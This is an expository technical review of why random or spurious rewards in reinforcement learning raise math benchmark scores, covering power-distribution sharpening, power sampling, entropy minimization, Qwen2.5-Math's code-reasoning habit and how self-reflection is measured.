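A fall in entropy improves a model's responses only if the correct ones become more likely. Distribution sharpening makes responses that were already likely even more likely and adds no new ones. If a model's likely responses are correct more often than its unlikely ones, random rewards could therefore raise its score by sharpening its distribution, without teaching it anything.

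### The power distribution

A common definition of sharpening raises the probability of each complete response to a power $\alpha > 1$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

This is the power distribution of the model $\pi$. If one response is twice as likely as another under the original model, it is $2^\alpha$ times as likely under the power distribution, or 16 times for $\alpha = 4$. When $\alpha$ is large, the most likely response has nearly all the probability.

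Suppose a model can give four answers to a problem, each in only one way.

| Answer | Original probability | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

If the first answer is correct, sharpening with $\alpha = 4$ raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.72. Before sharpening, the correct answer is already the most likely, but the model usually gives a wrong one because the three wrong answers have a combined probability of 0.60. If the second answer is correct, accuracy falls from 0.30 to 0.23.

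The fall isn't immediate. Accuracy in the second case first rises to 0.305 at an $\alpha$ of about 1.5, and returns to 0.30 at $\alpha = 2$. A theorem by Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, explains the turning point. They prove that the rate at which accuracy changes with $\alpha$ is the covariance between correctness and log-probability under the current power distribution. When every response is either right or wrong, this becomes

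$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}(\log \pi \mid \text{right}) - \mathbb{E}(\log \pi \mid \text{wrong})\Big)$$

where $P$ is the accuracy. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same difference between right and wrong responses to study when sharpening helps. In the second case, the difference is +0.11 at the start, because the wrong answers include two unlikely ones. By $\alpha = 4$ it is −0.24, because nearly all the wrong responses now give the first answer.

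A test score averages over many problems, so sharpening can raise it while making the model worse at some of them. On a test with only these two cases, $\alpha = 4$ raises the average if the first case makes up more than about 18% of the problems.

A model can reach the same answer in many ways, and *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that sharpening whole responses can then reverse which answer is more likely. Suppose ten different derivations lead to the right answer, each with a probability of 0.06, and one leads to a wrong answer with a probability of 0.40. The model is right 60% of the time. With $\alpha = 4$, it is right only 0.5% of the time, because the power distribution favors the most likely single response, which is the wrong one.

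### Sharpening tokens or whole responses

Lowering the sampling temperature also concentrates a model's output. At each position, sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises the probability of every possible next token to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.25 therefore uses the same exponent as $\alpha = 4$, but applies it to the probabilities of individual tokens instead of whole responses.

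Lowering the temperature and sampling from the power distribution give different results because temperature adjusts the probabilities of each token without accounting for what can follow it. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens, *a* and *b*, and responses of length two. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6, and a second *a* then follows with probability 0.9. If the first token is *b*, both continuations are equally likely. The responses *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* therefore have probabilities of 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20. With $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution starts with *b* 21% of the time, compared with 31% at a temperature of 0.5. The power distribution starts with *b* less often because it weights whole responses, and both responses that start with *b* are much less likely than *aa*.

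Clipping acts on single tokens, so if random rewards sharpen a model through clipping, the effect should be more like lowering the temperature than like sampling from the power distribution.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether sharpening alone could match reinforcement learning. They left the model's parameters unchanged and sampled from its power distribution, a method called power sampling. Sampling from this distribution exactly isn't feasible because its denominator is a sum over every possible response, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two probabilities.

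The program starts with a response $y$, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything from there on, at a low temperature. It accepts the new response $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(y')^\alpha}{\pi(y)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. The first fraction favors likelier responses, and the second corrects for the proposals' own preferences. Karan and Du build up each response in blocks of 192 tokens and make ten such attempts after adding each block. By their estimate, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. The program never checks an answer.

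With $\alpha = 4$, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%. Karan and Du also trained the same model using Shao and colleagues' implementation of GRPO with correct rewards, and it reached 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, power sampling did slightly better than GRPO, scoring 57.3% against 53.7%, though the GRPO model had been trained only on mathematics.

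Lowering the temperature alone raised the untrained model's score on MATH-500 to 69.0%, a gain of 19.4 points, compared with 25.2 for power sampling. Shao and colleagues' model started from a similar score and reached 70.8% after 300 steps of training on random rewards, so lowering the temperature gave almost the same result without any training.

The match may be a coincidence, because the two studies may have used different prompts, graders and sampling settings. Testing both models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would help settle the question. If training had only sharpened each token distribution, the most probable token would stay the same, and so would every response. Any gain under greedy decoding would therefore have another cause.

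### Is the power distribution the right target?

Power sampling could also work simply because it searches for likely responses, whether or not it samples from the power distribution, as Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. When they ran the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm for 400 steps, it behaved like a greedy search as $\alpha$ grew, accepting a new response almost only when it was more likely than the old one. They also tested a faster sampler, Power-SMC, which extends many responses in parallel and copies the promising ones. It kept so few distinct responses that changing $\alpha$ hardly affected the result.

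A much simpler search did nearly as well as Power-SMC. It extended 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept copies of only the four most likely. With Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, it scored 70.0% on MATH-500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution. They used the fact that it is the best possible policy for a particular reinforcement learning problem, which Tomihari and Sato also prove. If a policy $q$ earns a reward $r(y)$ and pays a penalty of $\beta$ times its divergence from the original model, the optimum is

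$$q^*(y) \propto \pi(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the reward is the response's log-probability under the original model and the penalty weight is $\beta$, the optimum is the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$, which is proportional to $\pi(y)^\alpha$. A penalty weight of one third gives $\alpha = 4$. With coin-toss rewards, every response has the same expected reward, so the optimum is the original model. Random rewards can therefore sharpen a model only through side effects of the training algorithm, such as clipping.

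The table shows percentage scores on MATH-500 from Talwar and colleagues, with $\alpha = 4$ or a temperature of 0.25. In the fourth row, the program samples 16 responses at low temperature and picks the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
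| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Likeliest of 16 | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Trained to match the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Training gave the best score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but not for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short responses. A response's probability is a product of numbers no greater than one, so short responses tend to be likelier. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token response has a probability of 0.36 and a 200-token response 0.000035. The short response is about 10,000 times as likely, or about $10^{16}$ times with $\alpha = 4$. The approximate samplers avoided this problem because they never got close to the power distribution.

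A better sampler can still do more than simple selection. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (a different paper with the same main title), kept the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm but favoured rewriting at positions where the entropy of the next token had just jumped, since these often mark a choice between lines of reasoning. With roughly the same number of tokens, their method beat picking the likeliest of many responses in all six comparisons at ordinary temperature and in five of six at low temperature.

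The dispute is over how best to find good responses among the likely ones. In all of these experiments with trained language models, more likely responses were better on average. Tomihari and Sato show that this relationship comes from the model, not the sampler. When they applied power sampling to a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random weights, the average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy stayed at zero.

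### Training a model on its own likely responses

Two studies from 2026 moved the extra computation of power sampling from inference to training. Tomihari and Sato drew responses to 500 training problems by power sampling and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate them. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had the model write 16 responses at a time, weighted each by its likelihood under the power distribution, computed with a frozen copy of the original model, and trained the model on the weighted responses. Neither method used the problems' correct answers. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 scores, in percent, for both methods and for power sampling.

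| Method | Karan and Du | Tomihari and Sato | Zhou and colleagues | Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 50.8 | 50.1 | 50.3 |
| Untrained, low temperature | 69.0 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| Power sampling, original method | 74.8 | 71.4 | 73.1 | – |
| Power sampling, rewriting at entropy jumps | – | – | 79.0 | – |
| Trained, ordinary sampling | – | 64.3 | – | 73.3 |
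| Trained, low temperature | – | 72.2 | – | 78.5 |

The method of Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gained 23 points at ordinary temperature. Two runs with other seeds gained 21 and 24 points, so this gain is much more repeatable than the gain from random rewards. At low temperature, the untrained model already scored 70.1%, and training added only 8.4 points. Lowering the temperature without training therefore achieves much of the gain seen at ordinary temperature.

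They also compared their method with GRPO by training a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base, for 300 steps with each. Their method scored 3.75 points higher on MATH-500, a difference of between one and two standard errors. Each step used only two problems, and 39% of the GRPO groups provided no gradient because all 16 responses had the same reward. The result shows that sharpening can match correct rewards in a short run, but not that it would do so in a long one.

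These results seem to conflict with those of Talwar and colleagues, who found that training towards the power distribution was unreliable. One likely reason is that the successful method, from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, has a slightly different target. They adjust the sampler's weights to remove an advantage that responses get from stopping early under the true power distribution. Their models are also much less sharpened than $\alpha = 4$ would imply. In a smaller model, they measured the sharpening that training had produced and got an exponent of about 2. Moderate sharpening with a correction for length may work better than matching the power distribution exactly.

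*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports that, with four-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning that only sharpened the distribution raised scores at first, but the scores collapsed as training continued. Training on rewards for correct answers remained stable and reached higher scores.

### Minimizing entropy directly

Other researchers have trained models to lower the entropy of each token, with no reward. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, without giving the model the answer. The model wrote responses, and the optimizer minimized the average entropy over their token positions. Each step raises the scores of tokens whose surprisal is below the entropy at their position and lowers the scores of the others.

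Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 53.0% to 78.8% after ten steps, a larger gain than Shao and colleagues got from 300 steps of random rewards. Chen and colleagues also cite Agarwal and colleagues, who minimized entropy directly and reported substantial improvements without verified answers.

The 78.8% figure probably overstates the typical result. Gao and colleagues repeated their experiments with 16 seeds and found that the average score on four mathematics tests could differ by a factor of two between seeds. They chose a training temperature of 0.5 for their main results partly because scores varied more at that temperature, making a high peak more likely.

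The average score across seeds also peaked at about step 10 and then declined, although entropy kept falling. This fits the worked example, where a little sharpening helps in both cases but a lot helps in only one. The decline could also come from damage unrelated to sharpening, since the learning rate was 40 times what Shao and colleagues used.

The benefit depended heavily on the model. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 23.6% to 24.3%, and that of a Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 44.1% to 39.1%. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which uses low entropy as a reward in reinforcement learning, reports gains in several model families. But its largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math models that started at or near zero because they did not follow instructions well. Lower entropy may have mostly corrected the format of their answers.

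Minimizing entropy directly can be enough to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, but this doesn't show that random rewards work in the same way. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the model also improved in many unclipped runs, in which entropy rose, so a gain doesn't require a fall in entropy.

### A model that became more certain but not more accurate

Lower entropy did not reliably improve accuracy in Chen and colleagues' runs with clipping on past AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy fell, but its score hardly improved, and one run converged to a low-entropy policy with poor accuracy.

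Chen and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of the problems. On easy problems, a strong model already gives most of its probability to correct responses, so concentrating it further does no harm and may help. On hard problems, most of the probability may be on wrong responses, which concentration would make more likely, as in the second case of the worked example. In support, they report that two stronger models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved steadily early in training on the same AIME problems.

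The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the stronger models could write responses of up to 8,192 tokens, twice the limit for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and had already learned to reason at length. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how often each model's most likely response was right before training, which they don't report.

Results from untrained models suggest a more specific explanation, that random rewards may act on tokens, as a lower temperature does. On the 2026 AIME, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 4.8% with ordinary sampling, 6.4% at low temperature and 13.1% with their version of power sampling, or about 1.4, 1.9 and 3.9 correct answers out of 30. Some of the model's most likely complete responses to hard problems are evidently right, but lowering the temperature rarely finds them. If random rewards work the same way, they should help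 a lot on MATH-500 and very little on AIME problems. The clipped runs fit this pattern, but no one has tested the explanation directly.

### Has anyone measured sharpening under random rewards?

No study appears to have measured whether random-reward training sharpens a model's distribution over whole responses. Most published measurements are of tokens, such as token entropy or the average probability of the sampled tokens. These can also change when the model starts to write more predictable text, which is different from sharpening the distribution as a lower temperature would.

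Researchers could compare pass@k before and after training. In the worked example, sharpening lowers the chance that eight attempts include the second answer from 94% to 88%, and the chance that they include the third from 83% to 31%. Sharpening should therefore lower pass@k on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

The average over a test could still rise, because sharpening also removes unlikely responses that are malformed or careless. The model trained by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues solved 88.5% of their MATH-500 problems in at least one of four attempts at ordinary temperature, up from 82.0%. Talwar and colleagues found that $\alpha = 1.5$ raised pass@k for large $k$, while stronger sharpening lowered it. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that pass@k is also limited because it measures only whether the model can still produce a correct response,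 not how probability is spread over the other responses. A change in pass@k alone would therefore not settle the question.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues offer a more direct test. If training has sharpened a model with exponent $a$, then for every possible next token $v$ in a context $c$,

$$\log \pi_{\text{new}}(v \mid c) = a \log \pi_{\text{old}}(v \mid c) + \text{constant}$$

A plot of the new log-probabilities against the old ones should give a line with slope $a$, where a slope of 1 means no sharpening. In their smaller model, the median slope was 2.02 after training on weighted responses and 1.14 after ordinary distillation, in which a model is trained to match another model's token probabilities. Applied to a model before and after random-reward training, the test would measure how much each token distribution had sharpened. If the model had instead acquired a new preference, such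 as for a particular opening word, that token would lie well off the line.

For whole responses, researchers could rank several responses to each problem by their probability before training, then check which ranks gain the most probability. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) did this for GRPO with correct rewards and found that training favored responses that were already likely.

Until someone runs such tests, we can check indirectly by comparing how temperature affects different models. If random rewards act like a lower temperature, they should help the same models. Lowering the temperature raised the MATH-500 score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 0.6 points in the tests of Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, and random rewards did not help that model either. But Qwen2.5-7B gained 13 points from a lower temperature in the tests of Karan and Du, 24 in those of Talwar and colleagues, and 26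 in those of Zhou and colleagues. Shao and colleagues found no clear gain from training the same model on random rewards. Either random rewards sharpened Qwen2.5-7B far less than a low temperature does, or the gain from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends on something besides sharpening.

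## What did random rewards make Qwen2.5-Math do more often?

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses to MATH-500. After training on random rewards, it did so in as many as 95.6%, although it had no way to run the code. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning, and in June 2025 they proposed that it was a main cause of the gains from spurious rewards. If they are right, random rewards can improve performance just by making a useful habit more common. Their measurements support part of this account, but more frequent code can't explain some of the improvements they found.

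### An example of code reasoning

One MATH-500 problem asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. The model writes the distance formula, a statement that it will use Python, and a short program whose main line is `distance = math.sqrt(dx**2 + dy**2)`. It then writes 10.816653826391969 as the program's output. The model predicted this number token by token, without running the program, and it is right to 16 digits. In Interconnects, Lambert compared a prediction of this kind with those of other models. OpenAI's o3 got about eight decimal places right without running code, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model went wrong at the fourth.

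The required answer is 3√13, not a decimal. The model finds it after the program, using ordinary algebra: √(36 + 81) = √117 = 3√13. In another published example, on polar coordinates, the model solves the problem in words and then adds code to check the result. Shao and colleagues count a response as code reasoning if it contains the string "python", so their count includes responses like these, in which the prose alone would have been enough.

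### Accuracy with and without code

The table gives results on MATH-500 before training. OLMo2-7B-SFT is a version of OLMo 2 that its developers fine-tuned on example responses.

| Model | Responses with code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
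| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |

The paper reports Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code as 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another. Only 28.0% is consistent with the model's overall score of 49.4%. The last figure for OLMo2-7B-SFT is based on only ten responses. The Llama models, OLMo2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote no code at all.

Shao and colleagues use these differences to explain why random rewards help some models and not others. They argue that the clipping bias strengthens common habits in every model, but only the Qwen2.5-Math models have a common habit that correlates with correct answers. Llama has no habit of writing code, and Qwen2.5-7B is wrong more often when it writes code.

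The accuracy gap doesn't show that writing code causes right answers. If the model wrote code mainly for easy problems, the gap would appear even when the code was useless.

Code use and accuracy also rose together during training. With most of the rewards, code use reached about 90% within 15 steps as accuracy climbed. With random rewards, both rose more slowly. With correct rewards, code use rose sharply and then fell, while accuracy stayed high.

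### How much of the gain came from switching to code?

Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code on them before training and after 150 steps. The table gives the results for random rewards. Some labels in the paper's chart repeat those for another reward, so the counts here are calculated from its percentages and totals.

| Response before, response after | Problems | Right before | Right after | Change |
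|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, code | 268 | 164 | 155 | −9 |
| Code, prose | 57 | 34 | 41 | +7 |
| Prose, code | 142 | 34 | 98 | +64 |
| Prose, prose | 33 | 15 | 31 | +16 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 325 | +78 |

With random rewards, 64 of the 78 additional right answers (82%) came on problems where the model switched from prose to code. That was the highest share among the five rewards, and correct rewards had the lowest, at 25%. The paper reports the average across all five, which is 58.3%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average is 78.7%.

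These shares show where the gain occurred but don't establish its cause. The model had solved only 24% of the problems where it switched to code before training, so these had the most room for any kind of improvement. Accuracy on them rose by 45 points, compared with 48 points on the 33 problems that the model answered in prose both before and after training. This second group is small, and its problems were probably easier, but the model could clearly improve without switching to code. Accuracy also rose on the 57 problems where it switched from code to prose.

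Code use rose from 65% to 82% over these 150 steps. If accuracy had stayed at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it, this shift would have raised the score by 0.17 × 32.9 = 5.6 points. The score rose by 15.6 points, so most of the improvement must have come from higher accuracy with code, without it, or both.

The same counts give accuracy by style after 150 steps with each reward:

| Training reward | Responses with code (%) | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) |
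|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.0 | 49.4 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Correct | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.8 | 82.1 |
| Majority vote | 72.4 | 76.4 | 74.0 | 82.6 |
| Wrong answer | 86.0 | 73.6 | 72.1 | 82.9 |
| Format | 93.2 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 76.5 |
| Random | 82.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 80.0 |

After training with any of the rewards, the model was more accurate without code than with it. With random rewards, accuracy with code had barely changed, while accuracy without code had almost tripled. The most accurate model also used code least. The trained models may have answered mainly the easier problems without code, which would raise their accuracy without code. But differences in difficulty could equally explain why the model was more accurate with code before training, which was the original reason for thinking that code helps.

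The untrained model's prose responses may have scored badly mainly because many lacked an answer the grader could read, rather than because of poor reasoning. With the default prompt, the grader could not read an answer in about 105 of the 500 responses. If all of these were prose, only 70 of the 175 prose responses had a readable answer, and 49 of those 70, or 70%, were right. This is the extreme case, since Shao and colleagues don't report how many of the unreadable responses were prose. They do observe that responses with code were less likely to get stuck repeating themselves, so code may have helped partly by leading the model to finish its answer.

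### Prompting the model to use Python

To test whether writing code causes the gain, Shao and colleagues first made untrained models open every response with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Change in MATH-500 score (points) | Score with Python opening (%) | Ordinary score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
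| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 18.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2 | 41.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2 | 36.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2 | 36.8 |

The Qwen2.5-Math models improved a lot, and most of the others got worse, as the code account predicts. The exception is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which wrote no code before training but gained ten points from a very low start.

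The test supports a causal role for code only if the opening affects nothing but code use, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B suggests that it has other effects. That model already used code in 92.2% of its responses, with an accuracy of 39.9%. If the opening had only raised code use to 100%, the score would have fallen by less than two points, but it fell by 19.4. The opening must have made the code worse or disturbed the response in some other way.

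The lorem ipsum prompt doesn't mention Python, yet it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by more than the Python opening did. A fairer control would be an opening of similar length that doesn't mention code. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 15-point gain is specific to Python.

### Rewarding and penalizing Python

The next test left the prompt unchanged and gave a response a reward of 1 if it contained the string "python" and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether its answer was correct. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its responses. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the Python opening, while other models improved little.

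Training on the Python reward gives better evidence than the prompting test because it avoids the model's sensitivity to prompts. It shows that rewarding code, with no information about the answer, is enough to improve these two models. But the reward also strengthens anything else that tends to appear with code. For example, if responses with code are more likely to end in a readable answer, the training will make readable answers more common too. Measuring accuracy only among readable answers would show how much this contributes to the improvement.

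Shao and colleagues then tried to take code away. They combined other rewards with a ban on Python, so that a response earned 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain the string "python". The effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B depended on the original reward:

- With the format reward, the model no longer improved.
- With the wrong-answer reward, it improved as much on MATH-500 as it did without the ban. It still gained on the AMC and AIME problems, but less.
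- With the correct reward, it still improved.

Unlike the format result, the wrong-answer result doesn't fit the code account. If the ban removed code, as it should have, the model trained with that reward reached the same MATH-500 score by writing prose. Shao and colleagues suggest that the wrong-answer reward also brings out other useful habits, such as less repetition.

The ban helped models that were bad at code reasoning, evidently by discouraging a habit that lowered their scores. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse when trained with the format or wrong-answer reward alone, but with the ban added it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively.

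None of the reported runs combined the ban with random rewards, which is the most relevant case here. Such a run would be hard to interpret, because code would never be rewarded and prose would be rewarded half the time, so the reward would favor prose and no longer be random. A cleaner experiment would keep the rewards random and prevent the model from writing code in training and testing by blocking the tokens that open a code block. If the model still improved, code would not be necessary for the gain.

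Shao and colleagues have made their claim more modest over time. In their 2026 conference summary, they describe code reasoning as one example of a habit that training can amplify, and as correlated with better performance.

### Gains without a change in code use

Two results from another group show gains from random rewards that code use can't explain. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit.

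With random rewards, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 40.8% to 57.5%, and its code use rose from 89.1% to 94.2%. This model is less accurate when it uses code, so the extra code should have lowered the score slightly. With correct rewards, code use fell to 12.4% and the score rose to 71.0%.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 60.4% to 69.2% on a set of puzzles about newly defined mathematical operations. It wrote no code on these puzzles before or after training. Random rewards lowered its score on MATH-500.

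Wu and colleagues report only one score for each setting, and results from training on random rewards vary so much between runs that chance could explain some of these gains. Shao and colleagues found no clear gain from random rewards in the same Qwen model. If the gains are real, code reasoning explains, at most, why random rewards help the Qwen2.5-Math models.

### Changed numbers and changed wording

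Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write code presumably comes from its pretraining data, which Alibaba has not published. Shao and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by altering a MATH-500 problem that asks for 999 in base six.

The model answered the original problem with a Python function and predicted its output as 4323, but the right answer is 4343. When the researchers replaced 999 with 1000, 998 or 100, the model wrote nearly the same function each time and gave the right answers, 4344, 4342 and 244. They then reworded the question as a story about counting objects using only the digits 0 to 5. For 999, 998 and 100, the model worked entirely in prose.

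| Number | Original wording | Reworded as a story |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | code, wrong | prose, right |
| 998 | code, right | prose, right |
| 100 | code, right | prose, wrong |
| 1000 | code, right | not reported |

Rewording reliably stopped the model from using code, but it didn't clearly make the model less accurate. Two of the three prose answers were right, including the one for 999, which the model had gotten wrong with code.

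Shao and colleagues infer that the model saw many mathematics problems with code solutions in pretraining, and that it writes code when a question is phrased like those problems. The examples fit this explanation well, but not simple recall of a stored answer, because the model failed on the published number and succeeded on the new ones. However, they all come from one problem, and converting between bases is a routine procedure that a model could easily learn from other sources. The paper also cites earlier work to support the broader claim that the model stays accurate when the numbers in benchmark problems change. Lambert notes in Interconnects that this work mostly tested models that had already been trained further, not the base models used here.

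### Models with known pretraining data

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 150 million and one billion parameters, so they knew what the training data contained. The data included three collections of solved mathematics problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 have solutions in code, each in a recognizable style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in prose, so the researchers could tell which collection a response resembled. They then applied reinforcement learning with correct rewards on school mathematics problems.

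The models soon converged on the style of a single collection, often within one pass over the training problems, and accuracy rose most during this change. Shao and colleagues propose the same kind of shift for Qwen2.5-Math, but here the source of the models' styles is known.

Models sometimes settled on a style that was less common at the start. One small model began with 62% of its responses in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of TinyGSM, but it soon wrote almost entirely in the TinyGSM style, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mix but settled on OpenMathInstruct1 instead, and its accuracy fell. The final style also depended on model size. With all three collections in the data, the small model settled on TinyGSM code, while the larger one ended up writing mostly prose.

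Accuracy can also improve within one style. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM became more accurate with reinforcement learning, and its programs increasingly followed that dataset's conventions, such as repeating the question in a comment at the top. Something similar could explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose more than its increased use of code alone would account for.

These runs used correct rewards, so they can't show which style random rewards would favor. If clipping bias strengthens whatever is already common, the model that began with 62% OpenMathInstruct1 responses should usually settle on that style under random rewards, even though correct rewards led it to TinyGSM. Repeating the experiment with coin-toss rewards and many seeds would test this prediction on a model whose most common style is not its most accurate.

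## Do weak rewards also bring out self-reflection?

If random rewards strengthen common habits, they should affect more than code reasoning. They may also affect self-reflection, in which a model checks or changes an earlier step of its response. This habit became famous with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Words such as "wait" became several times more frequent during training, which led to reports of an "aha moment" when the model learned to reconsider its work.

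No published study appears to have counted how often models self-reflect when trained on random rewards. The available evidence comes from untrained models and from training on correct rewards, and it gives little reason to think self-reflection explains Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains.

### How researchers count reflection

The simplest way to measure self-reflection is to count words that suggest it, but studies use different lists. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate". *Trust, But Verify* (2025) counts "wait", "however", "alternatively", "retry" and "recheck". The two sets of counts aren't comparable because the lists share only "recheck", and "however" also introduces ordinary contrasts.

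Liu and colleagues left out "wait" and "try again" because these often appear without any reflection. They kept 15 more specific phrases, but even these produced false matches. One response contained "check again" only because it described a search that tries one number after another. The choice of phrases can also make one model family look more reflective than another, because Llama models often used "think again", while Qwen2.5 models more often used "double-check" and "recheck".

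Some researchers have a second language model read the responses instead. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) has GPT-4o label four behaviors, including backtracking from an error and verifying intermediate results. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and found that it made mistakes too. For example, it labeled a response as reflective when the response had only tried 496 and then 492 while looking for a multiple of both 3 and 4. They therefore combined the two methods, using each to filter out the other's errors.

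A model used as a judge can even get the direction of a trend wrong. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 60 sentences written by OLMo 3, a newer Allen Institute model, before and after reinforcement learning. The experts' labels showed the share of sentences that revised something rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. One AI judge's labels for the same sentences showed it falling from 26.0% to 12.9%. Another judge's labels were much closer to the experts'.

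Response length is also a poor measure of self-reflection. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a push of −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Liu and colleagues show that, with correct rewards, this lets wrong answers grow longer, which can look like deeper reflection. When rewards are set by coin toss, the positive and negative pushes still cancel on average.

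Kou and colleagues also tested when a model writes "wait". They had OLMo 3 continue partial solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error added, and checked whether the word appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. The word therefore tends to mark errors, but if only one solution in ten contained an error, about four fifths of the responses with "wait" would follow correct work, and a word count would include them all.

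### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already produced self-reflection. They ran it on 500 mathematics problems and found a fair number of reflective responses. On a question about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." partway through its answer and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries. Nearly all the other base models they tested, including Qwen2.5 models, also produced some reflective responses.

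In OLMo 3, the word "wait" appeared only 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main stage of pretraining. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage on selected data that included worked reasoning. Kou and colleagues also examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18 cases.

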